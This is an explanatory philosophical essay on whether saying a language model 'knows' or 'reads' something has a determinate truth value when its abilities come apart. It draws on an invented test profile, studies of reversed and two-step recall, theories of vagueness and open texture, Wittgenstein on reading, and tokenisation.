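# Whether it is determinate that a language model knows, reads or understands when its abilities come apart

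## Language models, everyday mental words and abilities that come apart

A large language model is a computer program that produces text after being trained on a very large body of human writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People describe these programs with the words they use for one another, saying that the model knows who won the election, has read the contract or doesn't understand irony. Researchers do this too. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025), a qualified defence of this way of talking, points to published work on whether language models know what they know. An ascription is a statement that credits a system with a mental state or ability, such as "the model knows that p". Folk psychology is the everyday practice of describing and predicting behaviour with words such as know, believe, want and understand. People developed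 that practice by applying it to each other and, more loosely, to animals.

It can be hard to say whether a model knows, reads or understands something, even when nobody disputes how it behaves. Model A and its scores are invented for illustration. Testers examine it on one fact, that Henry Winstanley designed the first Eddystone Lighthouse, and ask it each question many times.

| Test | Example | Correct answers (invented) |
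|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Who designed the first Eddystone Lighthouse? | 98% |
| Paraphrases | Whose design was the first lighthouse on the Eddystone Rocks? | 90% |
| Reversed question | Which lighthouse did Henry Winstanley design? | 30% |
| Two-step inference | Which English county did the designer of the first Eddystone Lighthouse come from? | 55% |

The last question also depends on a second fact, that Winstanley came from Essex. Suppose A reliably supplies that fact when asked for it alone. Each row of the table is a task variant, one of several ways to test what people ordinarily count as the same knowledge or skill. The list of success rates is A's ability profile. Anyone who saw only the top row would say A knows that Winstanley designed the lighthouse, while anyone who saw only the reversed question would say A doesn't, or would suspect that A had learned an answer by rote.

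Real models have profiles of roughly this shape, though less extreme. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Among the facts that GPT-5 could reproduce when it saw the original passage up to the missing name, it answered direct questions for 82.9% and reversed questions for 74%. These are shares of many facts, while A's 30% is a rate for a single fact, so some individual facts could still look like A's. The evidence is weaker for the paraphrase row, since Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing, and stronger for the two-step question. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, asked models questions such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, and kept only those whose component facts the model had already answered correctly one at a time. The open models DeepSeek,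 Kimi and Nemotron, answering immediately and from memory, got between 37% and 64% of the combined questions right.

### Tokens, assistants and instances

A language model does not take in letters or words as such. Software first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and a token may be a whole word or a piece of one (which is why a model's trouble with counting letters is an odd sort of evidence about its mind). In training, the model computes a probability for every possible next token given the tokens before it:

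P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numerical strengths of the connections in its network, so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. It repeats this across trillions of words. To produce text, the program picks a next token, appends it, and feeds the longer sequence back into the model. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers on different runs, and a model can have a success rate on a single question. Calderon and colleagues collected eight answers to each of their questions.

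This first stage of training produces a base model. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe base models as good at continuing text plausibly but poor at following instructions. Developers turn the base model into a chat assistant by training it further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its answers. This second stage matters a good deal to how people talk about language models. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) observes that the model underlying the first ChatGPT was not a major advance in raw capability. The training for conversation and the public release gave people a system they could talk to directly.

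An instance is a model as it runs in one conversation, with that conversation's text as its context. Many instances of one assistant can run at the same time on identical weights, differing only in their context. That difference can have a large effect. When Detkov and colleagues also wrote the needed facts into the prompt, under invented names and among sixteen decoy chains of facts, every model answered all of the two-step questions correctly. So an instance with the lighthouse fact in its context may draw the inference every time, while the same model without it does so 55% of the time. Saying "the model knows" hides this difference. It is a further question which of the model, the assistant's persona and the instance has the belief, if any of them does.

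Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer. Each token they write becomes input for the next, which lets them solve problems with many dependent steps that no single pass through the network can solve. Written reasoning also helps with plain recall. Calderon and colleagues found that turning it on raised GPT-5's scores by 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reversed ones, shrinking the gap between them from 9 points to 2. A model's ability profile therefore depends on the setting it is tested under, and A's figures are for immediate answers. However, the written reasoning does not reliably show how the model reached its answer. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the logical validity of these traces can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is right.

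### Dissociations

A dissociation is a pattern in which a subject has one of two normally joined abilities and lacks the other. A patient who understands speech but can hardly produce it shows a single dissociation. This may be only because speaking is harder than understanding, and a moderate injury impairs the harder ability first. A double dissociation adds a second subject with the opposite pattern. In *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, the prototypical pair is patients with damage to Broca's area of the brain, who have trouble producing speech, and patients with damage to Wernicke's area, who have trouble comprehending it. A difference in difficulty alone cannot explain both patterns. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* proves a formal version of this point, that two measures cannot doubly dissociate if both rise and fall with one common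 source.

Researchers disagree about how much further the inference goes. Neuropsychologists have often taken a double dissociation as evidence of two separate modules in the brain. But *Systemic neuropsychology* cites a substantial older literature in which double dissociations arise in distributed networks without such modules, and a language model is a distributed network.

A's profile is a single dissociation, and it is graded, with 98% on one question and 30% on the other, whereas the textbook patient either has an ability or lacks it. Calderon and colleagues call a question direct when its answer is the name that comes second in the source text, so A's training texts presumably mentioned the lighthouse before Winstanley. A model B whose texts had the names in the opposite order might well do better than A on the question A fails and worse on the one A passes. The two models would then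 form a double dissociation over a single fact, caused by word order.

The best-known human case is the amnesic patient H.M. When he was 27, surgeons removed tissue from both of his medial temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy, and afterwards he could not retain memories of new experiences. He still got better at mirror drawing (tracing a figure while watching one's hand only in a mirror) over three days, although he did not remember having done the task before. *Learning to remember* recounts that researchers later found intact skills in amnesic patients across a wide range of perceptual and cognitive tasks.

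It seems natural to say that H.M. knows how to do the task but doesn't know that he ever practised it. The philosopher Jason Stanley and the neurologist John Krakauer reject this description in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* (2013), pointing out that someone had to tell H.M. afresh each time what the task was. On their view a skill includes knowledge of what to do to get started, so H.M. did not acquire one. The precision of his movements, which they call motor acuity, did improve. They accept the same test results as everyone else, and their disagreement is partly about what the word "skill" requires.

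### What one good answer is worth

Patients like H.M. are rare, so speakers have mostly managed without a rule for describing them. A person who can name Winstanley as the designer of the first Eddystone Lighthouse can nearly always say which lighthouse Winstanley designed, and can understand the question when it is reworded. So a teacher asks once and credits the pupil with knowing the fact. One correct answer is good evidence of the other abilities because people who have one usually have the rest.

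Teachers sometimes withdraw their judgement that a student knows a subject when the student's other results don't fit it. Grzankowski and colleagues imagine a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor starts to wonder whether the student cheated, or had memorised questions that the tutor kept reusing. Both suspicions make sense because we have a settled expectation of how arithmetic normally goes in human beings. We have no such expectation for language models. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue more generally that conclusions from psychological experiments rely on many background assumptions about how humans operate, and that there is no reason in advance to think the same assumptions hold for language models.

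As sceptics point out, A's 98% on the direct question is weak evidence about its performance on the reversed one. But its 30% on the reversed question is likewise weak evidence that the 98% reflected no real capability. On the sceptic's argument, as Grzankowski and colleagues present it, a model with some capability should succeed robustly at every type of task for which that capability is enough, so failure at one such task should make us less confident that the model has it. They accept that such reasoning can be informative, but argue that it works only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with the model having the capability.

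### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists usually describe such explanations using a distinction Noam Chomsky drew in 1965 between competence, the knowledge that underlies an ability, and performance, what a speaker does with it on a given occasion. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite having it because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf restate the distinction so that it does not presuppose a knower. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour on a task matches a standard of success, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They argue that researchers apply the distinction unevenly to language models, readily suspecting that a success does not reflect competence but seldom asking whether a model failed despite having it.

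A test can hide a competence by imposing an auxiliary demand, which is something it requires beyond the ability it is meant to measure. Millière and Rathkopf take their main example from work by Hu and Frank on grammar. A researcher can show a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask for the number of the better sentence, or can skip the question and compare the probabilities the model gives the two sentences. The second method often shows more sensitivity to grammar, since the first also requires the model to make explicit judgements about sentences. Unequal preparation can also hide a competence. In an earlier comparison on deeply nested sentences, people beat language models, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When the researcher Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did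 as well as people or better.

An auxiliary demand might explain A's 30%. Hu and Frank's case is persuasive because tracking grammar is plainly separate from judging sentences, and Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as auxiliary only if it is independent in this way. For A, the matching claim would be that answering the reversed question takes something beyond knowing who designed the lighthouse, much as an algebra exam takes steady nerves as well as algebra. Calderon and colleagues' results give this some support. When they offered a choice of answers, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, and for 9 of the 13 models they were easier. This looks like a person who can't recall a name but would recognise it at once. But someone else may hold that getting from Winstanley to the lighthouse is part of knowing this fact, so a model that usually can't do it unaided has at best part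 of the knowledge. The multiple-choice result doesn't refute this view, because its holder can accept the result and say that it measures recognition.

The distinction between competence and performance is useful only once we have said which competence we mean, and there is doubt about which competence "knows that Winstanley designed the lighthouse" requires. The phrase "ideal conditions" raises the same difficulty. If A would do much better on the reversed question after writing a page of reasoning, it is unclear whether the page would remove an obstacle to using knowledge A already had or let A work out something it did not yet know.

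### True, false or neither

None of this concerns whether models are conscious. Grzankowski and colleagues think that knowledge, belief and desire can be understood in undemanding terms, but they advise much more caution about phenomenal consciousness. Shevlin also sets consciousness aside, because psychologists routinely speak of unconscious attitudes and biases, and explain the behaviour of insects without first deciding whether insects feel anything. The philosopher John Searle, by contrast, held that only a conscious being can have states that are genuinely about anything. For someone who agrees with Searle and thinks models lack consciousness, "A knows that Winstanley designed the lighthouse" would be false even if every row of the table read 100%.

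Everyone else can give one of three answers. The ascription may be true, in which case the 30% reflects poor access to something that A knows. It may be false, in which case the 98% reflects a well-drilled response. Or it may be neither, because the meaning of "knows" and all the facts about A do not together settle the matter. An ascription is determinate when the meaning and the facts together settle whether it is true or false.

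The third answer is that the ascription is neither true nor false. It applies when an engineer has run every test and has the weights and the training texts, but still finds nothing in them or in the ordinary use of "knows" that settles whether the model knows. This is easy to confuse with ignorance, but an engineer who has not yet run the reversed question lacks a fact that she could find out in an afternoon. Indeterminacy can arise in more than one way, and not every case has the same remedy.

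## The ways in which an ascription can be unsettled

Several things could leave speakers unable to say whether model A knows who designed the first Eddystone Lighthouse. Those discussed below all concern a single word, such as "knows". Rival interpretations of A's whole behaviour that fit equally well would be a separate problem.

### Missing facts and double meanings

Kendrick, in *The Dynamics of Open Texture*, represents the possibilities still open in a conversation as a set of pairs ⟨w, c⟩, where w is a way the world might be and c is a convention, a rule that assigns to each word the things it applies to. When people wonder whether a scooter is a vehicle, the pairs differ in w if they agree about the word but don't know what a scooter is like. If they have all ridden the scooter and still wonder, the pairs differ only in c.

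This gives a test for ignorance of a fact. If everyone would agree once they had all the facts about A, the question was about w. If they would still disagree, something about "knows" is open as well. A learner of English can also be ignorant of c, but can ask a fluent speaker, whereas here the fluent speakers are in doubt.

Ambiguity is easier to fix. "Ann walked to the bank" is unclear until the speaker explains whether he means the river or the lender, which he can do at once because he had one of them in mind. An ambiguous word also can't take both senses at once, so "Ann and Tom both walked to the bank" can't mean, except as a joke, that Ann went to the river and Tom to the lender. The verb "know" has two senses that German separates, *wissen* for facts and *kennen* for people and places, but the puzzle over A's table concerns only facts. "The pupil and model A both know who designed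 the lighthouse" may be false, but it uses "know" in the same sense for both.

Still, a word can pass the joke test without standing for a single property. Brandom (2007) discusses the word "weight" in *Platforms, Patchworks, and Parking Garages*, a review of a book by the philosopher Mark Wilson. Some uses of "weight" fit mass, and others fit gravitational force, which decreases with distance from the Earth. Neither explains why we call astronauts in orbit weightless. Brandom denies that "weight" is ambiguous in the way "bank" is, because some of the same inferences hold across its uses.

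### Borderline cases

Words such as "heap" and "pink" are vague because they have borderline cases, to which they neither clearly apply nor clearly fail to apply, even for someone who has all the relevant facts. The usual test for vagueness is a series of small steps. For example, a series of models might all answer direct, paraphrased and two-step questions about the lighthouse perfectly, while each scores one point lower than the last on the reversed question, from 100% down to 0%. Someone who says that the first model knows may well doubt that the last one does, but she won't be able to point to the step where she ought to change her mind.

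People can remove this kind of unclarity by stipulation. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, give the example of agreeing to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres tall. Such a stipulation is a sharpening, a permissible way of making a vague word precise. To be permissible, it must fit what the word already means, so a rule that counted a man of 1.50 metres as tall and a man of 1.90 metres as short would not be a sharpening.

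Hardness is a closer comparison than height, because height varies along one scale and A's results vary along four. Brandom takes the example from Wilson's book. We can test a sample's hardness by squeezing it, which suits rubber, scratching it, which suits ceramics, or striking it, which suits metals, and the tests don't always agree. For materials in between, the verdict can depend on which familiar material we started from, and there may be no plain fact about which of two samples is harder. There may likewise be no plain answer to whether A knows the lighthouse fact better than a model with the opposite strengths. People can also have mixed profiles, and Eric Schwitzgebel's term "in-between belief" covers some of them.

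### Supervaluation

Supervaluation, which Kit Fine set out in 1975, is one of several ways philosophers have proposed to assign truth values to sentences with vague words. A sharpening is a permissible way of making the vague word precise, and on each sharpening the sentence is either true or false. The sentence counts as true without qualification if it is true on every sharpening, false if it is false on every sharpening, and neither otherwise.

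Suppose "knows" has four permissible sharpenings for the lighthouse fact, each of which requires 80% success on one task variant.

| A system knows the fact if it gets at least 80% on | A's score (invented) | "A knows who designed the lighthouse" |
|---|---|---|
| direct questions | 98% | true |
| paraphrases | 90% | true |
| reversed questions | 30% | false |
| two-step inferences | 55% | false |

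A passes two and fails two, so the ascription is neither true nor false.

The figure of 80% is arbitrary, but for A it hardly matters. Write t for the threshold, and s_min and s_max for a system's lowest and highest scores. The ascription is then

- true if s_min ≥ t
- false if s_max < t
- neither if s_min < t ≤ s_max

A's lowest score is 30% and its highest is 98%, so the ascription is neither determinately true nor determinately false at any threshold above 30% and up to 98%. A model that scores 82% on everything knows the fact at a threshold of 80% but not at 85%. If both thresholds are permissible, it is borderline too, but only because people haven't fixed a number. Choosing either threshold would settle whether this model knows the fact, but not whether A does.

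Supervaluation keeps some sentences about A true. "A knows who designed the lighthouse or A doesn't" is true because it holds on every sharpening, although neither half is true by itself. Many people find this hard to accept. But supervaluation also preserves connections that a competent speaker would insist on. For example, if A knows the fact, so does any model that does better than A on every row.

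The result depends heavily on which sharpenings are permissible. If reversed questions and inferences test something other than knowing this fact, only the top two rows remain and the ascription is true. If the only permissible standard is 80% on all four variants together, the ascription is false. Adding that standard to the four in the table does not change the result for A, which would fail it.

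Teller, in *Predicates Without Extensions*, endorses two of R. M. Sainsbury's objections. The first is that supervaluation must appeal to appropriate sharpenings, and "appropriate" is itself vague, so the method assumes much of what it should explain. The second is that if the middle category has exact edges, a single heartbeat could move someone from the set of children to the set of borderline cases, which Sainsbury thought absurd. It seems just as absurd that one more wrong answer in a thousand could move a model from "true" to "neither". Adding a category of borderline borderline cases only creates new edges. The second objection is a good one against exact edges, but it does less to show that A is not in the middle, because A's scores are nowhere near an edge. The worry about "appropriate" bears on A more directly, because someone has to decide whether the reversed question belongs in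 the table.

### Open texture

So far the doubts about "knows" resemble those that speakers have always had about "tall" or "hard". In 1945 Friedrich Waismann pointed to a different kind of doubt. A word has open texture when its past use leaves undecided how it applies to some unforeseen cases. Waismann imagined seeing and stroking a cat that later grew to a gigantic size or came back from the dead. Nothing that anyone has said or done with the word "cat" settles whether this creature is a remarkable cat or a new species. J. L. Austin made the same point about a goldfinch that explodes or quotes Virginia Woolf (Ogleznev 2022, *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*). We wouldn't know what to say about such a bird, but we wouldn't conclude that we had been wrong to call it a goldfinch.

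Waismann mixes two worries here. One is that I may be unable to rule out that the animal next door will start to grow, which is ignorance about the future. The other is whether a giant would be a cat, and I could be unsure about that even with the giant in front of me. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's Open Texture* criticises Waismann for not keeping such semantic and epistemic points apart. Shapiro and Roberts advise readers not to rely too heavily on his talk of verification, and define open texture purely by what use and the other facts leave undetermined. On that definition, the example still works despite the criticism.

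Shapiro and Roberts also discuss a real case. Speakers once assumed that, adoption and stepmothers aside, the woman who produces the egg, the woman who carries the child and the woman who rears it are the same person. Medicine has since separated these roles. If three women each play one of them, asking which is the real mother is fruitless. The word "mother" had seemed perfectly definite because the assumption behind its use had held.

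This suggests that we can recognise open texture by looking for an assumption that speakers relied on and that the new case breaks. For "knows", the obvious candidate is the assumption that the abilities in A's table occur together. But "knows" was never quite as definite as "mother", since people have always half-remembered things, so A's case probably involves both vagueness and open texture.

Waismann held that more exact rules can cure vagueness but not open texture. Ogleznev illustrates this with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's rule against vehicles in a park. The park-keeper might define a vehicle as a mechanical device for transport that is noisy and pollutes the air, which deals with roller skates. Then somebody arrives on a silent electric motorcycle. Ogleznev follows Waismann in calling open texture the possibility of vagueness, which stays however often we repair the definition.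 (Philosophers who think that "gold" names a natural kind, whose boundaries science discovers, often exempt such words.)

Shapiro and Roberts list three things a community can do about an unforeseen case. It can simply decide the case, let the word's use vary with people's interests, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". A community that did any of these with "knows" would be adding to the rules for the word, and it would be misleading to call the outcome a discovery about A.

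### Mass before Einstein

Sometimes later science shows that a word had been straddling two things. In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), the philosopher Hartry Field considered what physicists before Einstein meant by "mass". Relativity offers two candidates. Proper mass, or rest mass, m₀, is the same whatever a body's speed. Relativistic mass grows with the speed v:

m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²)

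where c is the speed of light. Newtonians believed that a body's mass doesn't change with its speed, which is true of proper mass only. They also believed that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true of relativistic mass only. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Field's conclusion was that their word did not determinately refer to either quantity and partially referred to both. This is partial denotation.

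This kind of indeterminacy differs from ambiguity in that the speaker can't clear it up. Someone who says "bank" can tell you which kind he means, but Newton could not have told you whether by "mass" he meant rest mass or relativistic mass, because he had no way of distinguishing them. He didn't need to, since at the Earth's orbital speed of about 30 kilometres per second the two differ by about five parts in a billion.

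Many Newtonian sentences were still true. "The Sun has more mass than the Earth" is true of both quantities. The problem arises only for sentences whose truth depends on which quantity is meant. "Knows" might work similarly if it partially denotes both having a fact stored and being able to use it. People would rarely have one without the other, so "the pupil knows who designed the lighthouse" would be true on either reading. Whether A knows it could depend on the reading. This is only a possibility, since psychology has no theory that divides knowledge as neatly as relativity divides mass.

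### The islanders and the aeroplane

In 1982 Mark Wilson described islanders who see an aeroplane for the first time. Jackman (1999), in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*, gives a version in which the island's only flying things are birds. The islanders call them "aves", and believe that all aves are alive and that only aves can fly. An islander named Edwin sees a plane in the sky and calls it an ave. When it lands, he concludes that some aves are not alive, and thinks he meant "flying thing" all along. If he had first seen the plane on the ground, he would have said it was not an ave. On seeing it take off, he would have concluded that things other than aves can fly, and would have thought he had always meant "bird". In the draft paper *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?*, the plane has already crashed when Edwin finds it, and he classes it as a house.

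To test for an accident of this kind, we can imagine the same speakers meeting the new case in a different way. If they would have reached the opposite verdict with equal confidence, their actual verdict doesn't show what the word already meant. English speakers met today's language models mostly as chat assistants that answer direct questions. If they had first met them as phone keyboards that finish sentences, they might now find it just as natural to say that such a program only predicts the word "Winstanley". Nobody can test this guess, but it isn't far-fetched.

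Jackman argues that later use helps to fix what a word meant earlier. His example is "Grant's zebra", a name that naturalists introduced around 1820 for a kind of zebra found in Kenya. They later gave the name "Chapman's zebra" to another kind, in what is now Zimbabwe, and only then found that the two interbreed near the Zambezi and belong to one species. Jackman argues that if they had explored the Zambezi first, "Grant's zebra" would have come to name the whole species. Yet we now say that it always meant the Kenyan kind. On his view, if the future is open, the name's meaning was unsettled in 1820, but it is now settled that the name meant the Kenyan kind even then.

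By the same reasoning, someone who says today that A knows who designed the lighthouse might turn out to have spoken truly because of how people use "knows" in 2050. *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* objects that Edwin would need an unchanging belief about "ave" with a gap for future events, and that nobody can explain how such a belief connects with events that haven't happened. The objection assumes that Edwin's readiness to revise his use must rest on a further belief, which Jackman's defenders can deny. A simpler reason for caution is that Edwin's claim to have meant the same thing all along is poor evidence, since he would have made it whichever way things went. Even if Jackman is right, use in 2050 can't help anyone who has to describe A now.

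### Clear content with a borderline truth value

"A knows who designed the lighthouse" may have definite content even if it is neither clearly true nor clearly false. Suppose somebody says "Tom is bald" when Tom's hair is thinning. The content of the sentence is clear, since every English speaker can describe what Tom's head would have to look like for it to be clearly true or clearly false, but its truth value is borderline. In other cases the content itself is unsettled. Suppose that Edwin, before any plane arrives, says that no ave will ever be made of metal. He is presumably right if he is talking about birds, but the first plane will prove him wrong if he is talking about flying things. Leaving aside Jackman's appeal to later use, nothing in Edwin's mind or his community's practice determines which prediction he is making, so his sentence has no determinate content.

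Supervaluation doesn't capture this difference. If we treat the two readings of "ave" as sharpenings, Edwin's prediction is neither true nor false once the plane has come, which is the same result as for Tom. To tell the cases apart, we have to ask whether speakers share an understanding of what the sentence rules out.

The difference affects what people can do with an ascription. If "A knows" has clear content, someone who trusts the speaker can rule out that A fails every kind of question, and two people who disagree about A agree on the sort of line to draw but not on where to draw it. If it doesn't, they may not be contradicting each other, and a researcher who wants to check the claim must first choose an interpretation of it. For example, Calderon and colleagues' study tested GPT-5 on facts it could reproduce from the original passage, and the model scored above 80% on direct questions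 and below 80% on reversed ones. The sentence "GPT-5 knows at least 80% of these facts" is therefore true if knowing is answering direct questions and false if it is answering reversed ones. A reader given only that sentence cannot tell which result it describes.

Teller argues that talk of the property a word expresses is an idealisation, like physicists' treatment of water as a continuous fluid. The fluid theory works well even though it ignores molecules, and talk of properties works well wherever the word's application is clear enough. Teller rejects the choice posed by the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who argues that a word like "thin" must pick out a sharply defined property, or nearly everything we say would be mere noise. Shapiro and Roberts similarly distinguish clarity from precision. A word is clear if it is well enough defined for the situation in which people use it, and precise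 only if it is defined for every possible situation. "Knows" can therefore be clear when a teacher applies it to pupils and still leave A's case open.

### A boundary nobody can find

Epistemicists, of whom Williamson is the best known, deny that there is any gap between true and false. In their view, vague words have sharp boundaries that we can't locate. One grain of sand, for example, makes the difference between a heap and no heap. Likewise, A either knows who designed the lighthouse or doesn't. The engineer who has run every test knows A's scores but not where the boundary of "knows" lies. She could sensibly be 60% confident that A knows, whereas supervaluationists think there is no hidden answer to be confident about.

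Williamson's argument starts from two principles. Let s be any meaningful sentence.

1. Either s or not s.
2. "s" is true if and only if s, and "s" is false if and only if not s.

Two principles together imply that "s" is either true or false. The first is that either s or not s, and the second is that "s" is true if s and false if not s. The supervaluationist accepts the first but rejects the second, because she takes "true" to mean true on every sharpening, that is, on every acceptable way of making the vague words precise. Model A knows the fact on the sharpening that requires only direct answers, but "A knows the fact" isn't true on every sharpening. Williamson replies that "true" doesn't ordinarily mean this, since "Tom is thin" is true as long as Tom is thin.

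Williamson uses margins for error to explain why we can't find the boundary. If people had used "heap" slightly differently, its boundary would have been slightly elsewhere, so someone who guessed it correctly could easily have been wrong, and a lucky guess isn't knowledge. The explanation fits A less well, because A does very well by one standard and badly by another, rather than falling a point or two short of some familiar standard. The epistemicist has to add that a small change in how much speakers care about reversed questions would move A across the boundary.

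Teller asks how a word could acquire an exact boundary. People have only finitely many ways of telling things apart, but any exact boundary has uncountably many close alternatives. Even the definition of the metre, by Teller's figures, leaves an uncertainty of 2.5 parts in 10¹⁶. For "knows" to have an exact boundary, speakers' habits would have to settle exactly which combinations of the four scores count as knowing, including combinations that no speaker had met before language models existed.

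Williamson answers that if the facts about use and the environment are not enough to bring something under a word, that alone means the word doesn't apply to it. So if past use of "knows" leaves A's case open, A doesn't know who designed the lighthouse. But the result depends on which word one starts with. Past use of "is ignorant of" seems to leave A's case just as open, so by the same reasoning A isn't ignorant of who designed the lighthouse either.

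## Reading

Someone who uploads a contract to a chat assistant and gets back an accurate summary will probably say that the assistant has read the contract. "Read" is easier to examine than "know" because much of reading can be observed. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what understanding is, found that looking for a hidden mental process did not help, and turned to reading to make the matter clearer (sections 156 to 171).

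### Wittgenstein's reading machines

In his discussion of reading in the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein does not count understanding the text as part of reading. He counts saying aloud what is written or printed, writing from dictation, and playing from a score as reading. Affeldt (2026) notes in *As If I Could Read the Darkness* that this use is narrow, since people elsewhere in the *Investigations* read gauges, tables and faces.

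Even in the narrow sense it is hard to say what reading consists in. A practised reader takes in some words of a newspaper as whole shapes, and he can read aloud correctly while thinking about something else. A beginner spells the words out, guesses some from the context and perhaps knows part of the passage by heart, in which case his teacher says that he isn't really reading. Wittgenstein argues that the difference needn't lie in what goes on in their minds, since for any single word the same thing may pass through both. He also imagines a fluent reader who has taken a drug and reads out an unfamiliar text correctly, while feeling that he is reciting it from memory. It would be strange to conclude from this feeling that he wasn't reading.

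Wittgenstein concludes that we use "read" for a family of cases and apply different criteria in different circumstances. He tests the idea that to read is to derive sounds from letters by a rule. A pupil who copies print into handwriting by looking up each letter in a table is clearly deriving one from the other. He would still be deriving if he always wrote the next letter along, b for A and c for B. But suppose he also increases the shift by one letter each time an A comes up. If he keeps adding changes like this, at some point we can no longer tell his procedure from a random one.

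Wittgenstein's best-known example concerns people trained as reading machines, to turn writing into speech. An untrained pupil looks at a word and makes a sound that happens to be right. A bystander says that he is reading, but the teacher says it was an accident. The pupil goes on to get more and more words right, until the teacher says, "Now he can read!" Wittgenstein thinks it makes no sense to ask which word the pupil read first unless we lay down a definition, such as the first word of the first fifty that he reads correctly in a row. The teacher hasn't missed anything the pupil did. With a machine like a pianola, by contrast, we could say that it began to read once somebody had connected certain parts.

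This is a convincing case of a question about reading that has no answer even though no facts about the pupil's behaviour are missing. But the vagueness is ordinary, since "He can read" is borderline for a while during the training and plainly true at the end of it. The example concerns one ability becoming reliable, so it gives little support to the idea that a system with only some of a reader's abilities neither reads nor fails to read. Section 142 comes closer to supporting that idea. Wittgenstein says there that the use of a word is clearly laid down only for normal cases, and that the more abnormal the case, the more doubtful it becomes what we should say. But he doesn't argue that any particular abnormal case lacks an answer.

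Wittgenstein considers the objection that a better knowledge of the brain would reveal when a pupil began to read. He answers by asking what we really know about such connections, which was a fair reply about pupils in his day but is a weaker one about language models. Like the pupil, a model acquires the ability without anyone wiring it in, but engineers can save its weights at every stage of training and examine them, as they could examine the mechanism of a pianola. If a model's accuracy at reproducing text jumped from 5% to 95% within a few steps, people would naturally say that it began to read there. If accuracy rose smoothly, even a complete record of the weights would not show which word the model read first, unless people agreed to count some connection as the one that matters for reading.

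Commentators disagree about how much the passage establishes. *Wittgenstein on Reading* (1985), a doctoral dissertation, interprets the passage as purely negative, an attack on explaining what "reading" means by mental states, experiences or functions of the brain. Hanna (2024), in *Caveat Lector*, also finds in it the positive claim that in all reading the letters have some causal influence on the reader. The text gives this claim limited support, since Wittgenstein is mostly asking why we imagine that we can feel such an influence, and he remarks that we normally establish causes by experiment. Still, his remark suggests that a good way to test whether the letters influenced what someone said is to change them and see whether he says something else.

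### Four parts of reading

Outside Wittgenstein's discussion, people expect a reader to do more than say the words aloud. Someone who has read a contract has made out the marks on the paper, recognized the words, understood what they mean, and can use that information, for instance by refusing to pay a fee that the contract rules out. A fluent adult does all of this at once, but brain damage or unusual development can leave a person with some of these abilities and not others.

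In 1892 the French neurologist Jules Dejerine described a man who could no longer read after a stroke. He could still write correctly from dictation, but he could not read back what he had written. He saw the letters well enough to say that an A looked like an easel, but he could not name them. Neurologists call this pure alexia. Such a patient can make out the marks and understand speech but can no longer get from the marks to the words. Wittgenstein's definition of reading includes writing from dictation, so by that definition the patient can still do one kind of reading. Many patients with the condition work out words by naming one letter at a time, so long words take them much longer than short ones.

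Hyperlexia is nearly the reverse. Some children, many of them autistic, read aloud early and fluently but understand little of what they read. Philip Gough and William Tunmer proposed a formula in 1986 that separates the two abilities:

R = D × C

Here R is reading comprehension, D is skill at decoding print and C is comprehension of spoken language, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A child with D = 0.9 and C = 0.2 gets R = 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Her parents might say that she reads well but understands little of what she reads, and nobody would think they had left something out. Anyone who then asked whether she really reads would have to explain whether they meant D or R.

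Of these human cases, covert reading is the strongest candidate for having no answer to whether the patient read the word. In the 1980s the psychologist Eleanor Saffran and her colleagues flashed words at patients with pure alexia, too briefly for them to spell the words out. The patients said they couldn't read the words, and some denied having seen a word at all. Yet when made to guess, they did better than chance at telling real words from invented ones and at sorting words into simple categories of meaning. The words clearly influenced their choices, through something connected with meaning, but the patients could neither say the words nor tell that they had taken them in. Specifying which part of reading we mean doesn't help much here, because even recovering a word divides into registering it and being able to report it.

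### How tokens hide letters

Chat assistants were for years notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". This is what happens when someone asks a model to count them:

1. Software splits the word into tokens, for example "str", "aw" and "berry".
2. It replaces each token with a fixed number, say 310, 88 and 5012.
3. The network looks up a long list of values for each number, called an embedding, which it acquired in training. Nothing in the list spells the token out.
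4. To count the r's, the model must have picked up from its training that these tokens contain one, none and two of them, and must then add these up to three.

The division of text into tokens depends more on frequency than on spelling or grammar. In the usual method, byte-pair encoding, software starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair. The results differ between models. According to *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026), "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes from four to nine tokens.

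A model can still learn some spelling, because its training texts include dictionaries, word games and people spelling out their names. It is like someone who has only heard English but has picked up how some words are spelled. Grzankowski and colleagues therefore compare the strawberry error to a perceptual limit rather than a cognitive one. If a man miscounts the letters on a distant sign because he can't see them clearly, his mistake isn't evidence that he is bad at counting.

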